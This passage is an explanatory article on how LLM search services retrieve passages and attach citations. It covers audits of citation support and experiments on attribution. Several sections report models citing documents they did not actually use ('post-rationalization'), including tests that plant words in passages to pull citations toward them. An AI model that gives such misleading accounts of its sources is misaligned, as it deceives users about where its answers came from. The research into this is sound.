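# Tracing how retrieved sources shape answers in LLM search: concepts, visual tools and evidence

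## How LLM search works and where its steps are hidden

In LLM search, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to predict what comes next, writes an answer from documents that a web search service has just retrieved. Examples include Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary results), Google's conversational AI Mode, and the search function of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The user sees a few paragraphs and some links, but usually can't see the queries the service ran, the pages it found and dropped, or the passage the answer's wording came from.

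These services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Google also calls grounding. The system finds relevant passages, puts them in the model's prompt and generates an answer. RAG exists because what a model learns in training is stored in fixed parameters. As Abbasi (2026) explains in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of LLMs in web research, this knowledge reflects the data available at training time and goes out of date. Retrieval supplies newer or more specialised information.

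An invented case makes the steps concrete. In December, somebody asks an LLM search service, "How much is an annual pass to the Harbour Museum?" Five passages on the web matter here:

- A, the museum's price page: 48 euros.
- B, a newspaper article: 48 euros.
- C, an old blog post: 40 euros.
- D, a page of opening hours: no price.
- E, a notice from the museum: 52 euros from 1 November.

E comes seventh in the service's ranking, and only A to D reach the model. The model writes "48 euros [B]", but the correct price is 52 euros. Anyone who clicks the citation will find the same wrong figure in the newspaper.

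### From the question to a short list of passages

Some answers involve no search. OpenAI's help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, says ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reported figures from the search-marketing company Ahrefs in which most free, logged-out ChatGPT answers skipped search. Readers can't always tell whether ChatGPT searched. OpenAI says only that responses using web search "may include citations", so an answer without links may or may not have involved a search.

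When ChatGPT searches through an outside provider, it typically rewrites the question first. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the first results come back, for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which includes a name the researcher never typed. ChatGPT can also use saved memories and location to write queries. If a user who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan restaurants in that city.

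In Google's version of this step, called "query fan-out", the model generates a set of related queries and the system runs them at the same time. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, Google lists "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" among the possible extra queries. Search Engine Journal reports that Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, has described the system as forking into parallel retrievals, then combining their results to answer the original question.

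The way a system rewrites a question determines what material the later steps can use. A query such as "Harbour Museum annual pass" favours price pages, while "Harbour Museum price change November" would probably have ranked E higher. Yet OpenAI's instructions for reviewing a response describe only citations, previews and a list of sources. They don't mention a list of the queries. The search consultancy Resoneo (2026) calls Web Guide the only Google surface that shows its own retrieval funnel. Web Guide, an experiment that sorts results into themes under a short synthesis, was still opt-in and limited to the United States in July 2026.

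The queries run against an index that the service prepared beforehand. *RAGTrace* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a visual tool for inspecting RAG systems, describes the usual preparation. Software converts the documents to plain text, splits the text into passages (many papers say "chunks") short enough for the model's input limit, and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

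Where the splits fall can change an answer. If a split separates "from 1 November" from "52 euros", neither half of notice E is much use. Users can't see the splits because a citation normally opens the whole page. In a guide for website owners, Google says they don't need to break their pages into pieces, because its systems can handle several topics on one page and "show the relevant piece to users". So Google's systems do some selection within pages, but the guide does not explain how.

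At search time an embedding model turns the query into numbers as well, and the system compares it with the stored passages. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a query vector $q$ and a passage vector $p$,

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. For example, $q=(3,4)$ and $p=(4,3)$ score $24/25=0.96$, while $q$ and $(4,-3)$ score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

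A score like this measures closeness in meaning. A, B, C and E all concern the price of the same pass, so all four lie near the question, and the formula does not favour the newest passage or the museum's own. Abbasi warns that embedding search can return texts that are similar in meaning but factually irrelevant. Older methods that match words are fast and precise for names, but a search for "annual pass" may miss a page about "yearly membership". Hybrid systems combine the two scores but need more computation. Large search engines also have other information. Google's index holds signals of topicality and freshness, so a service built on it could use these to rank E higher.

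The system then keeps only the best $k$ passages. Often it first retrieves a longer list and passes it to a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates before the cut. A typical reranker reads the question and one passage together, which takes more computation than comparing stored vectors, so it is used only on a short list. In the museum case, $k$ is 4 and E ranks seventh. Raising $k$ to 7 would have let in E and two other passages of unknown value. Cheng and colleagues treat the number of passages as a trade-off between completeness and redundancy, and no setting suits every question. The user sees neither the ranks nor the passages just below the cutoff.

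### From the short list to an answer with links

The service then builds the prompt by joining its own instructions, the question and the selected passages, which are called the context. How much of each page these passages contain varies. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, reproduced in part in Schwartz's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026), describes a first step for AI Overviews that examines the ranked results for relevance and then gives the model snippets from them. According to Todorovic, the model also receives titles and further page context. A linked page can therefore contain a good deal that the model never received. If the museum's price page carried a banner about the November increase, for example, a reader who opened the page might assume that the model had ignored the banner, when the snippet may have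 left it out.

Generation proceeds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$P_\theta(y_t \mid I, q, C, y_{<t})$$

Here $I$ stands for the instructions, $q$ for the question, $C$ for the context, $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far, and $\theta$ for the parameters that hold the learned knowledge. The service picks a token, appends it to the answer and repeats. The probability of the token "48" depends on all five together, and the computation does not label the figure as coming from A, from B or from training.

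To add citations, a system can have the model write source markers as it generates the answer, or it can match finished sentences to pages afterwards. Google says its model synthesises the response from the web results "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information", which it calls corroboration. If that is accurate, a linked page agrees with the answer, but the model may not have drawn the statement from that page. In the museum case, the model could have taken 48 from the price page and still cited the newspaper.

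Google then chooses which of the supporting links to show. According to Schwartz's extract, Google's systems balance relevance and quality signals against the need for a clear layout on desktop and mobile and a diverse set of sources. Because layout and variety affect which links appear, a missing link is only weak evidence that a page played no role in the answer.

### What Google and ChatGPT displayed in late 2026

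Most of the visible changes in autumn 2026 concerned these last links. Google's generative features displayed them as inline icons, grouped source cards and expandable carousels with site names and article titles. Google announced clearer links and more context about sources on 15 October, in *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026). *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the update would add more inline links, thumbnails and carousels to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

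But a month later, Google was testing source icons at the very bottom of AI Overviews, where they had earlier appeared at the top. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*, objected that this might make sources even harder to find. Google also stopped naming the model in the header of AI Mode, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*. This matters little to most people, but anyone trying to reproduce an answer needs to know which model wrote it, because two models can write different answers from identical context.

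Clicking a citation in ChatGPT opens its source, and pointing at one in a desktop browser shows a preview. A Sources button, when available, lists "cited sources and other relevant links", but OpenAI does not specify whether the model received the other links as context. In November some users also saw experimental layouts: web results alone, web results ahead of the usual answer, or a short answer with a "See more" button and web results beneath it. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats*, collected these sightings but could not replicate any of them, so they are weak evidence of what most users saw. A list of results beside the answer would make comparison easier, but those results need not match what went into the prompt.

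Website owners can use Search Console, Google's reporting tool, to see their "impression share", which is how often AI responses for a group of queries included a link to their site. A page that shaped many answers but was never linked would score zero.

OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. It advises users to open a cited source, check that it supports the answer, look at its date and turn to an authoritative source when accuracy matters. In the museum case, a reader who followed this advice would find that the newspaper supports the price of 48 euros. Its date might raise a doubt, but the museum's price page, the obvious authority, also gives 48. The reader would find the notice only by looking further, and nothing in the answer indicates that it exists.

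### Why an answer hides more than a list of results

Some of this opacity is a design choice. The service's software handles the rewritten queries, the ranks and the finished prompt, so the company could log them and show them to users. Other parts are harder to remove because they come from combining many texts into one.

A ranked list shows each result separately, with its own title, site name and snippet, and the user compares them. For the museum question, an ordinary page of ten results would have shown 48, 48 and 40 within a few lines of one another, with E in seventh place. The disagreement would have prompted some readers to look further. An LLM answer resolves the disagreement before the reader sees it and gives a single figure, with no sign that the sources contained others.

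The model can also draw on what it learned in training. A museum's old price may well be in the training data, in which case the model might write 48 with or without the retrieved passages. So even when the answer matches a passage, a reader can't tell from the match whether the model used the passage or its training.

The same wrong sentence can also come from different stages. In the museum case, retrieval failed because E never reached the model. If E had been in the prompt and the model had still written 48, the reader would have seen the same answer. The first fault requires better ranking, while the second requires the model to use its context better. Experts whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed said they struggled to tell whether an output was inaccurate because retrieval had missed the relevant information or because the model had misread it. The team built RAGTrace partly to separate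 these two causes.

Those interviews are among the few direct accounts of how users experience the problem. The team recruited 12 people through forum posts and word of mouth. They were four researchers on LLMs and RAG and eight specialists in other fields who often used language models. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and included a demonstration of how the person normally worked. Six out of seven domain experts (the paper's count, although the team had recruited eight) had no clear idea how the retrieval step worked, and all of them thought knowing this would increase their trust in the output.

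The figure is easy to overinterpret. The interviewers had to explain RAG to the domain experts before asking whether they would want to deploy it, so unsurprisingly few could describe its retrieval step. The claim about trust is also limited, because it is the participants' prediction about themselves. Perhaps more telling, 10 of the 12 saw no effective workflow for dealing with hallucinations, meaning fabricated content. One of them, a nuclear engineer, checked answers by hand or gave the same task to different models and compared the results, and called both methods very inefficient.

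Researchers who search for datasets described similar habits to Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to semantics*. The team held online focus groups on 2 December 2024 with 27 people: doctoral students, academics, data service staff, and analysts in local government or the third sector. It asked them to imagine using an LLM to find data on fuel poverty. Almost all expected the search to be faster, but they still wanted a results page so that they, not the model, would choose the dataset. A direct link to the data and its documentation was among the most common requests in every group. One participant asked for a "descriptive analysis around how the search has been done", with the number of datasets examined and the top five suggestions.

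Halstead and colleagues acknowledge that no LLM tool dedicated to finding research data existed at the time, so these wishes are based on experience with general chatbots. They still fit the complaint in *SoulSeek*, a study of LLM search on social media (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), that opaque retrieval and generation limit both understanding and control.

One focus group participant proposed asking the same question several times in slightly different words and seeing which answers recurred. This can expose an unstable answer, but it would do little to help the museum visitor, who would probably get 48 euros every time as long as the same four passages filled the prompt. To find the fault, the visitor would have to know that E was on the list but never reached the model.

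### Six relations between a passage and an answer

"Showing the sources" can refer to any of the following relations, and one may hold for a passage when the others do not.

- **Retrieved:** the search returned the passage as a candidate, as it did A to E.
- **Given to the model:** the passage was part of the prompt, which holds for A to D.
- **Attended to:** the model's internal attention weights, which set how strongly each earlier token feeds into the next, were high on the passage.
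- **Influential:** without the passage, the model would have been less likely to write the statement.
- **Supportive:** a reader could conclude the statement from the passage, as with A and B for "48 euros".
- **Cited:** the answer links the statement to the passage, here B alone.

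## Citations: whether a source supports a statement and whether the model used it

Of the six relations, an outsider can check only citation and support using just the answer and the linked pages. Most audits of LLM search therefore measure whether the cited pages support the answer. Determining whether the model used those pages when it wrote the answer is a separate task that requires experiments on the model.

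### When a source supports a statement

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test for support. When a system cites a passage $P$ for a statement $s$, the passage supports the statement if an ordinary reader would agree that "according to $P$, $s$". The paper calls a statement that passes "attributable to identified sources" (AIS).

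In one example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The statement "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" counts as supported, although the number 25 appears nowhere in the paragraph, because a reader can do the subtraction. A chatbot would more likely write "he was 25 years old", and the person judging that sentence has to spell out what it means in the conversation before checking it against the source.

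The test also specifies a time at which to read the statement. In the museum example, "an annual pass costs 48 euros", read in December, is a statement about the price in December, but newspaper article B may be months old. A strict reader might refuse to say that B supports the statement, while most would probably accept that it does. Rashkin and colleagues allow either judgment, since they ask only that the reader agree "with a chosen level of confidence".

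A source can support a false statement. Rashkin and colleagues test for support without checking whether the source is reliable, which they leave to other measures. So the citation to B can pass the test even though the museum now charges 52 euros.

### Scoring a whole answer

Two measures apply this test to a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

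$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{statements with full support from their citations}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose the service had written a longer answer about the museum:

| Statement | Citation | What the cited passage contains |
|---|---|---|
| An annual pass costs 48 euros. | B | The price, 48 euros |
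| The museum closes on Mondays. | D | Opening hours, with Monday closed |
| The pass also admits one guest. | A | Prices, but nothing about guests |
| Holders can cancel at any time. | none | |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations do their job, so precision is 67%.

Precision and recall are each easy to improve without helping the reader. If the service deleted the citation to A, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. If it attached all four passages to all four sentences, recall would still be 50%, but precision would fall to 19% because only 3 of the 16 citations would support their sentence (A and B for the price, D for the closing day). Some sentences need two passages together to support them. For "the price rose from 40 to 48 euros", an auditor would have to decide whether a citation that supplies only one of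 the two prices counts as support.

Neither measure accounts for which statement the user cares about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to "three months". If all five are correct, they raise the average precision even though the fact the user asked for has no citation.

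A sentence such as "Let me look into that" lowers citation recall even though it needs no source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) audits three open-source deep research systems, which search many times and then write a long report. To avoid this problem, it discards any sampled sentence that doesn't need a citation before looking for mistakes.

### What audits of deployed services found

The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) treats a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues as the founding audit of this kind, because it showed that an answer can look well sourced even when its citations don't support it. The services have changed a great deal since then, so the 2026 figures are the ones to rely on.

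Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the 98,020 claims. Most of the other 11.0% were claims that no cited page mentioned (7.0% of all claims) or that a cited page contradicted (2.7%). For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its sources described the mission as looping around the Moon without entering orbit.

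The 11% may well be too high, because the researchers' software did not read social media and video pages, which overviews cite fairly often. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather pages caused a similar problem, because the forecast had often changed by the time the software fetched the page. But the audit counted a claim as supported if any cited page backed it, and the median overview cited eight pages. A reader who opens only the link beside each claim could easily find claims unsupported more often.

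Two people checked 100 of the judge model's verdicts, and their final labels matched 98 of them. This is reassuring, but the sample included only 20 verdicts for each of the five labels. The queries were also unusual in that about half concerned sports.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reported a much worse result for the same product. In this analysis cited sources supported only 67% of 4,876 claims. Oumi is a company that sells tools for building AI models, and it used its own unreleased model as the judge. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions made by OpenAI. I suspect

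 that the main difference lies in the text compared. Xu and colleagues searched the whole of each cited page, while Oumi looked only at the fragment that Google's link pointed to. A fact two paragraphs below the fragment would count as supported in one audit and unsupported in the other. Webb concedes that Google's model may have used text outside the fragments.

Oumi also compared overviews from late 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model, with overviews from early 2026, when it used Gemini 3. The share of all queries for which the overview gave the correct answer but contained at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The comparison covered only 158 queries, so this is weak evidence of a trend. A New York Times article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, incorrectly presents these figures as shares of the correct answers. Google objected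 that the benchmark contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching".

The same article gives an example of an unsupported answer. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Google linked to three pages: a Facebook post that gave no date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

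The broadest evidence on chatbots comes from *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. Judge models then looked for a page that supported each claim. Across the services and settings, only 30–46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Other citations in the same answer supported a substantial further share. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any page the researchers could examine.

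Human annotators agreed with 93% of a sample of these judgments. The paper also rated how factual the claims were, on a scale up to 5. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47 and claims without any support averaged 2.84. The difference is in the expected direction, but the ratings are rough. In the team's validation of its quality scores, the judge came within one point of the human score only 67–77% of the time.

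Invented links are now a small part of the problem. Amani and colleagues classed only 1–2% of cited URLs as hallucinated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented links from real pages that don't support the claim. It reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

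*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and harsher audit, tested nine search and deep research configurations on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. More than half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and experts in various fields supplied the rest. The audit uses two grids, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Citation accuracy, or precision, is the number of cells marked in both grids divided by the number of citations. Citation thoroughness is the same number divided by the total number of support relations. In the paper's worked example, four of seven citations are accurate and there are ten support relations, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

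Unlike recall, thoroughness falls when an answer leaves out a citation to a supporting page, even if another cited page already supports the statement. In the museum answer, page A also gives the price of 48 euros, so citing only page B lowers thoroughness.

Among the deep research modes, accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemini to 79.1% for GPT-5. GPT-5's ordinary web search scored 31.4%. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported varied more, from 12.5% for GPT-5 deep research to 97.5% for Perplexity deep research. These numbers warrant caution because the judge model's verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.62 on 100 test cases, which the paper calls moderate. The paper's text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, while its table gives 50.3%. GPT-5 deep research scores exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which may be a coincidence.

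In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, DW reported. The answers were collected from the assistants' free consumer versions between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and Search Engine Journal notes that the broadcasters shared a set of 30 core questions. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

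The 31% can't be compared directly with the 11% for AI Overviews, because the journalists counted answers while Xu and colleagues counted claims. The difference therefore doesn't show that Google improved threefold. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even with 11% of claims unsupported, 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

Accuracy scores cannot replace these audits. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that the best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news. It recorded which outlets the chatbots cited but did not test whether the cited pages supported the answers.

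None of the audits would reliably catch the error in the museum answer, because B does list the price as 48 euros. Catching it requires judging whether B is a good source for a current price. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### Why support does not show where a statement came from

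Amani and colleagues describe the claims with support only in uncited results as relying on those results. Their judge models tested something narrower, namely whether the text of a page backs the claim. A page can do that even if the model took the claim from somewhere else. Readers make the same leap when they check a citation:

1. The answer cites source S for a statement.
2. S supports the statement.
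3. So the statement came from S.

The first two lines describe texts that anyone can compare. The third is about what caused the model to write the statement, and it doesn't follow from the first two. In the museum case, B passes the support test whether the model took 48 from B, from A or from its training.

It is still sometimes reasonable to infer that the model used a source because the source supports the statement. If the answer had been "52 euros [E]" and the museum had posted the notice yesterday, the model could hardly have got the figure anywhere else. The inference is weakest for familiar facts that appear on many pages, because the model probably learned them in training and several passages in the context may repeat them.

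Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the cited document was among those retrieved as context, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Audits that check whether sources support statements test only the second condition. Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design if the system adds them after writing the answer, even if they are accurate.

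A model that writes citations as it goes can also cite a document it didn't use. Asked for the capital of Germany, it might write "Berlin" from learned knowledge and then look for a document to support it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If the document says Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct and the output is identical to that of a model that used the document. A reader can catch a wrong citation, such as one to a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

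### The planting test

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. They took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, the model received the five best passages and wrote an answer with citations.

The researchers then took a cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase. They ran the model again with the altered document and checked whether it now cited this document for the phrase. The phrases averaged only two to four tokens. The words "Emperor penguin" alone at the end of an unrelated text don't state a fact, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore them.

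How often the model cited a document with the added phrase depended on which document the researchers chose. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but never cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only the reruns in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer (63–70% of reruns).

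The test shows that a few matching words can change which document the model cites, so the citation is an unreliable guide to where a statement came from. But it doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful. The model may have used the right passage and cited it properly the first time, then cited the wrong document only after the researchers added a decoy. For the same reason, 57% is not the rate of unfaithful citations in normal use, although the paper's abstract uses the phrase "up to 57% of the citations".

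The gap between 12% and 57% also has a fairly benign explanation. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" looks much more like an answer to a question about penguins than a passage about tax law with the same ending does. Some readers might even say the penguin passage supports the statement.

Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume an irrelevant insertion does not change how the model produces the answer. They did not examine the model's internal states to check this. They call their evidence limited because it comes from one model and one set of questions.

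### A reproduction with a control

The original experiment had no measure of how often the model would have cited the altered document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one in September 2026. They ran the same context with and without the planted words and subtracted:

$$\text{Attr}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{control})$$

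They used a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and told it to end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and appended them to another passage.

In one example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage from the article on him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon's summary, even though the Ledger passage was still in the context.

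For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction. The model always picked the most probable next token, so it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the original answer did not cite that passage. For passages from unrelated questions, the researchers had to measure the control rate, and the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 records.

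The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. When only citations for the sentence in question are counted, planting the words had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. Counting any citation to the passage would be misleading. The base model cited it in 79–90% of runs with the planted words, but in every run without them, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited. Wallat and colleagues describe the stricter kind of count, so the finding doesn't overturn their 55%.

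The main results concern relevant but uncited passages. The table shows the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the planted passage, for the base model and three search agents that other teams trained from it.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
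| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That figure fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the base model's rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The much lower rate on RAGTruth might come from its web text or its longer answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

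The rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, and the way of counting explains only part of the difference. Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun, whether or not the four words came back. Even with no planting, the words came back in only 60–74% of answers. Counting only the answers where they came back would raise the Natural Questions figure from 14% to about 23% at most. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the model, the prompt or the choice of words.

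"Unfaithful" is also too strong a word for what the test can show. The one-in-seven figure measures how easily planted words can attract a citation. It is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use. A citation that moved may have been faithful before the researchers planted the words, and one that stayed may still be a post-rationalization if the model already knew the answer and kept citing the best-matching passage.

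Khan and Bhuyan note that citing the altered passage could also count as following instructions, since the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and the planted words were in that passage. They did not check flagged cases by hand to see how often this reading fits. It seems to fit the Ledger case poorly, since the planted words there break off before naming a role or a film.

The three agents had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output passes a check. All three earned rewards for correct final answers, and R-Search also earned them for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on citing the right passage. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no clear difference from the base model on any dataset. R-Search had higher rates than the base model on all four datasets, but only the increase on RAGTruth, 3 percentage points, was statistically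 clear.

The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a big improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. The agents normally run their own searches, but the researchers turned these off and gave every model the same five passages, which kept the comparison fair. An agent that chooses its own sources might cite them differently. The agents also had extra training on search data that the base model didn't have, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

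### Whether a reader needs more than support

A reader who only wants to check a fact may not care whether the model used the cited source. If the museum's price page lists 48 euros, the visitor can rely on the page whether the model read it before or after producing the number. People also sometimes write a date from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody calls the reference false.

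This reply is largely right when a reader is checking a single fact and opens the source. A support check would catch many of the bad citations in these experiments. The cited passage contained the answer's wording only because Khan and Bhuyan had pasted it in, and they worry that a careful reader would find it there and be reassured. Normally, a reader who opened a cartoon summary to check a fact about Heath Ledger would find nothing about him and become suspicious.

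Faithfulness matters more when sources disagree. Suppose the model had received notice E along with the other passages, but had learned the old price in training. It writes 48 and cites B because B matches, and it would have cited B whatever E contained. A reader who opens B and sees 48 may assume that the model compared the passages and found that the evidence favoured 48. B supports the statement, but the citation adds little to the model's own guess.

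The origin of a statement also matters to anyone who wants to correct it. If the figure came from B, a correction in the newspaper could change the next answer. If the figure came from training, the model may keep writing 48 and cite another page.

Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be so complex that it is hard to check whether they support a statement, and that people in these fields need to know the model used the source. This argument is less convincing, because a model can use a document and still misread it, so a lawyer would have to read the judgment even if the model had used it.

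Even if the model had taken 48 directly from B, which would have made the citation faithful, the museum visitor would still have been given the wrong price. But a developer who wants to know whether B produced the figure has to remove B from the context and run the model again, because reading B can't show whether the model used it.

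## Influence: whether the answer changes when a source is removed

A passage influences a statement if the model would be less likely to write the statement without it. To test this, researchers remove the passage from the context, run the model again and measure the change. They call the removal an ablation, and they call the whole task context attribution.

A passage can influence an answer without supporting it. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe a small model, Phi-3-mini, that refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake in New York. They had hidden a string of characters in the article to provoke a refusal, but their method traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the string. The sentence about the protester seems to have caused the refusal, although it supports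 nothing in the answer.

Most methods keep the original answer and calculate how probable it would have been with a different context, rather than generating a new answer to compare with it. To test one statement, they also hold the earlier part of the answer fixed. Below, $f(S)$ is the probability that the model writes the statement when the context contains the set of passages $S$.

Removing text can change the meaning of what remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a context includes a sentence on where John lives, then one on where Charlie lives, then one saying that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If an ablation deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John and the last sentence becomes false.

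### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Suppose a developer can rerun the museum question and always keeps C (the old blog post) and D (the opening hours) in the context. The invented probabilities of "48" are:

| Passages in the context | Probability of "48" |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.95 |
| A, C, D | 0.94 |
| B, C, D | 0.93 |
| C, D | 0.05 |

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn and records the drop:

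$$\text{drop}_i=f(\text{all passages})-f(\text{all passages except } i)$$

Either passage is enough to produce "48", so each source looks unimportant when removed alone. The probability drops by 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 without the museum's price page A, and by 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 without newspaper article B. If the developer removes both, it falls to 0.05, and the model will probably write C's 40 euros instead.

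Shapley values avoid this problem by also testing smaller contexts. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are passages. Imagine adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average gain:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

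$N$ is the set of all $n$ passages under test, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in $S$ come before $i$. A and B have only two possible orders. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.94, a gain of 0.89. If A comes second, it raises the probability from 0.93 to 0.95, a gain of 0.02. A's average gain is therefore 0.455. B's gain is 0.88 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, an average of 0.445.

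The two values add up to 0.90, the difference between having both passages and having neither. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists this as one of four properties that together hold only for the Shapley value. Two of the others are that passages that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and that a passage that never adds anything gets zero.

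A Shapley value is still ambiguous on its own. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two AI models with identical outputs: each gets a value of one half, although either could be dropped without loss. The same arithmetic applies to passages. Suppose the probability is 0 with neither passage and 1 with both. Three quite different situations then give the same Shapley values:

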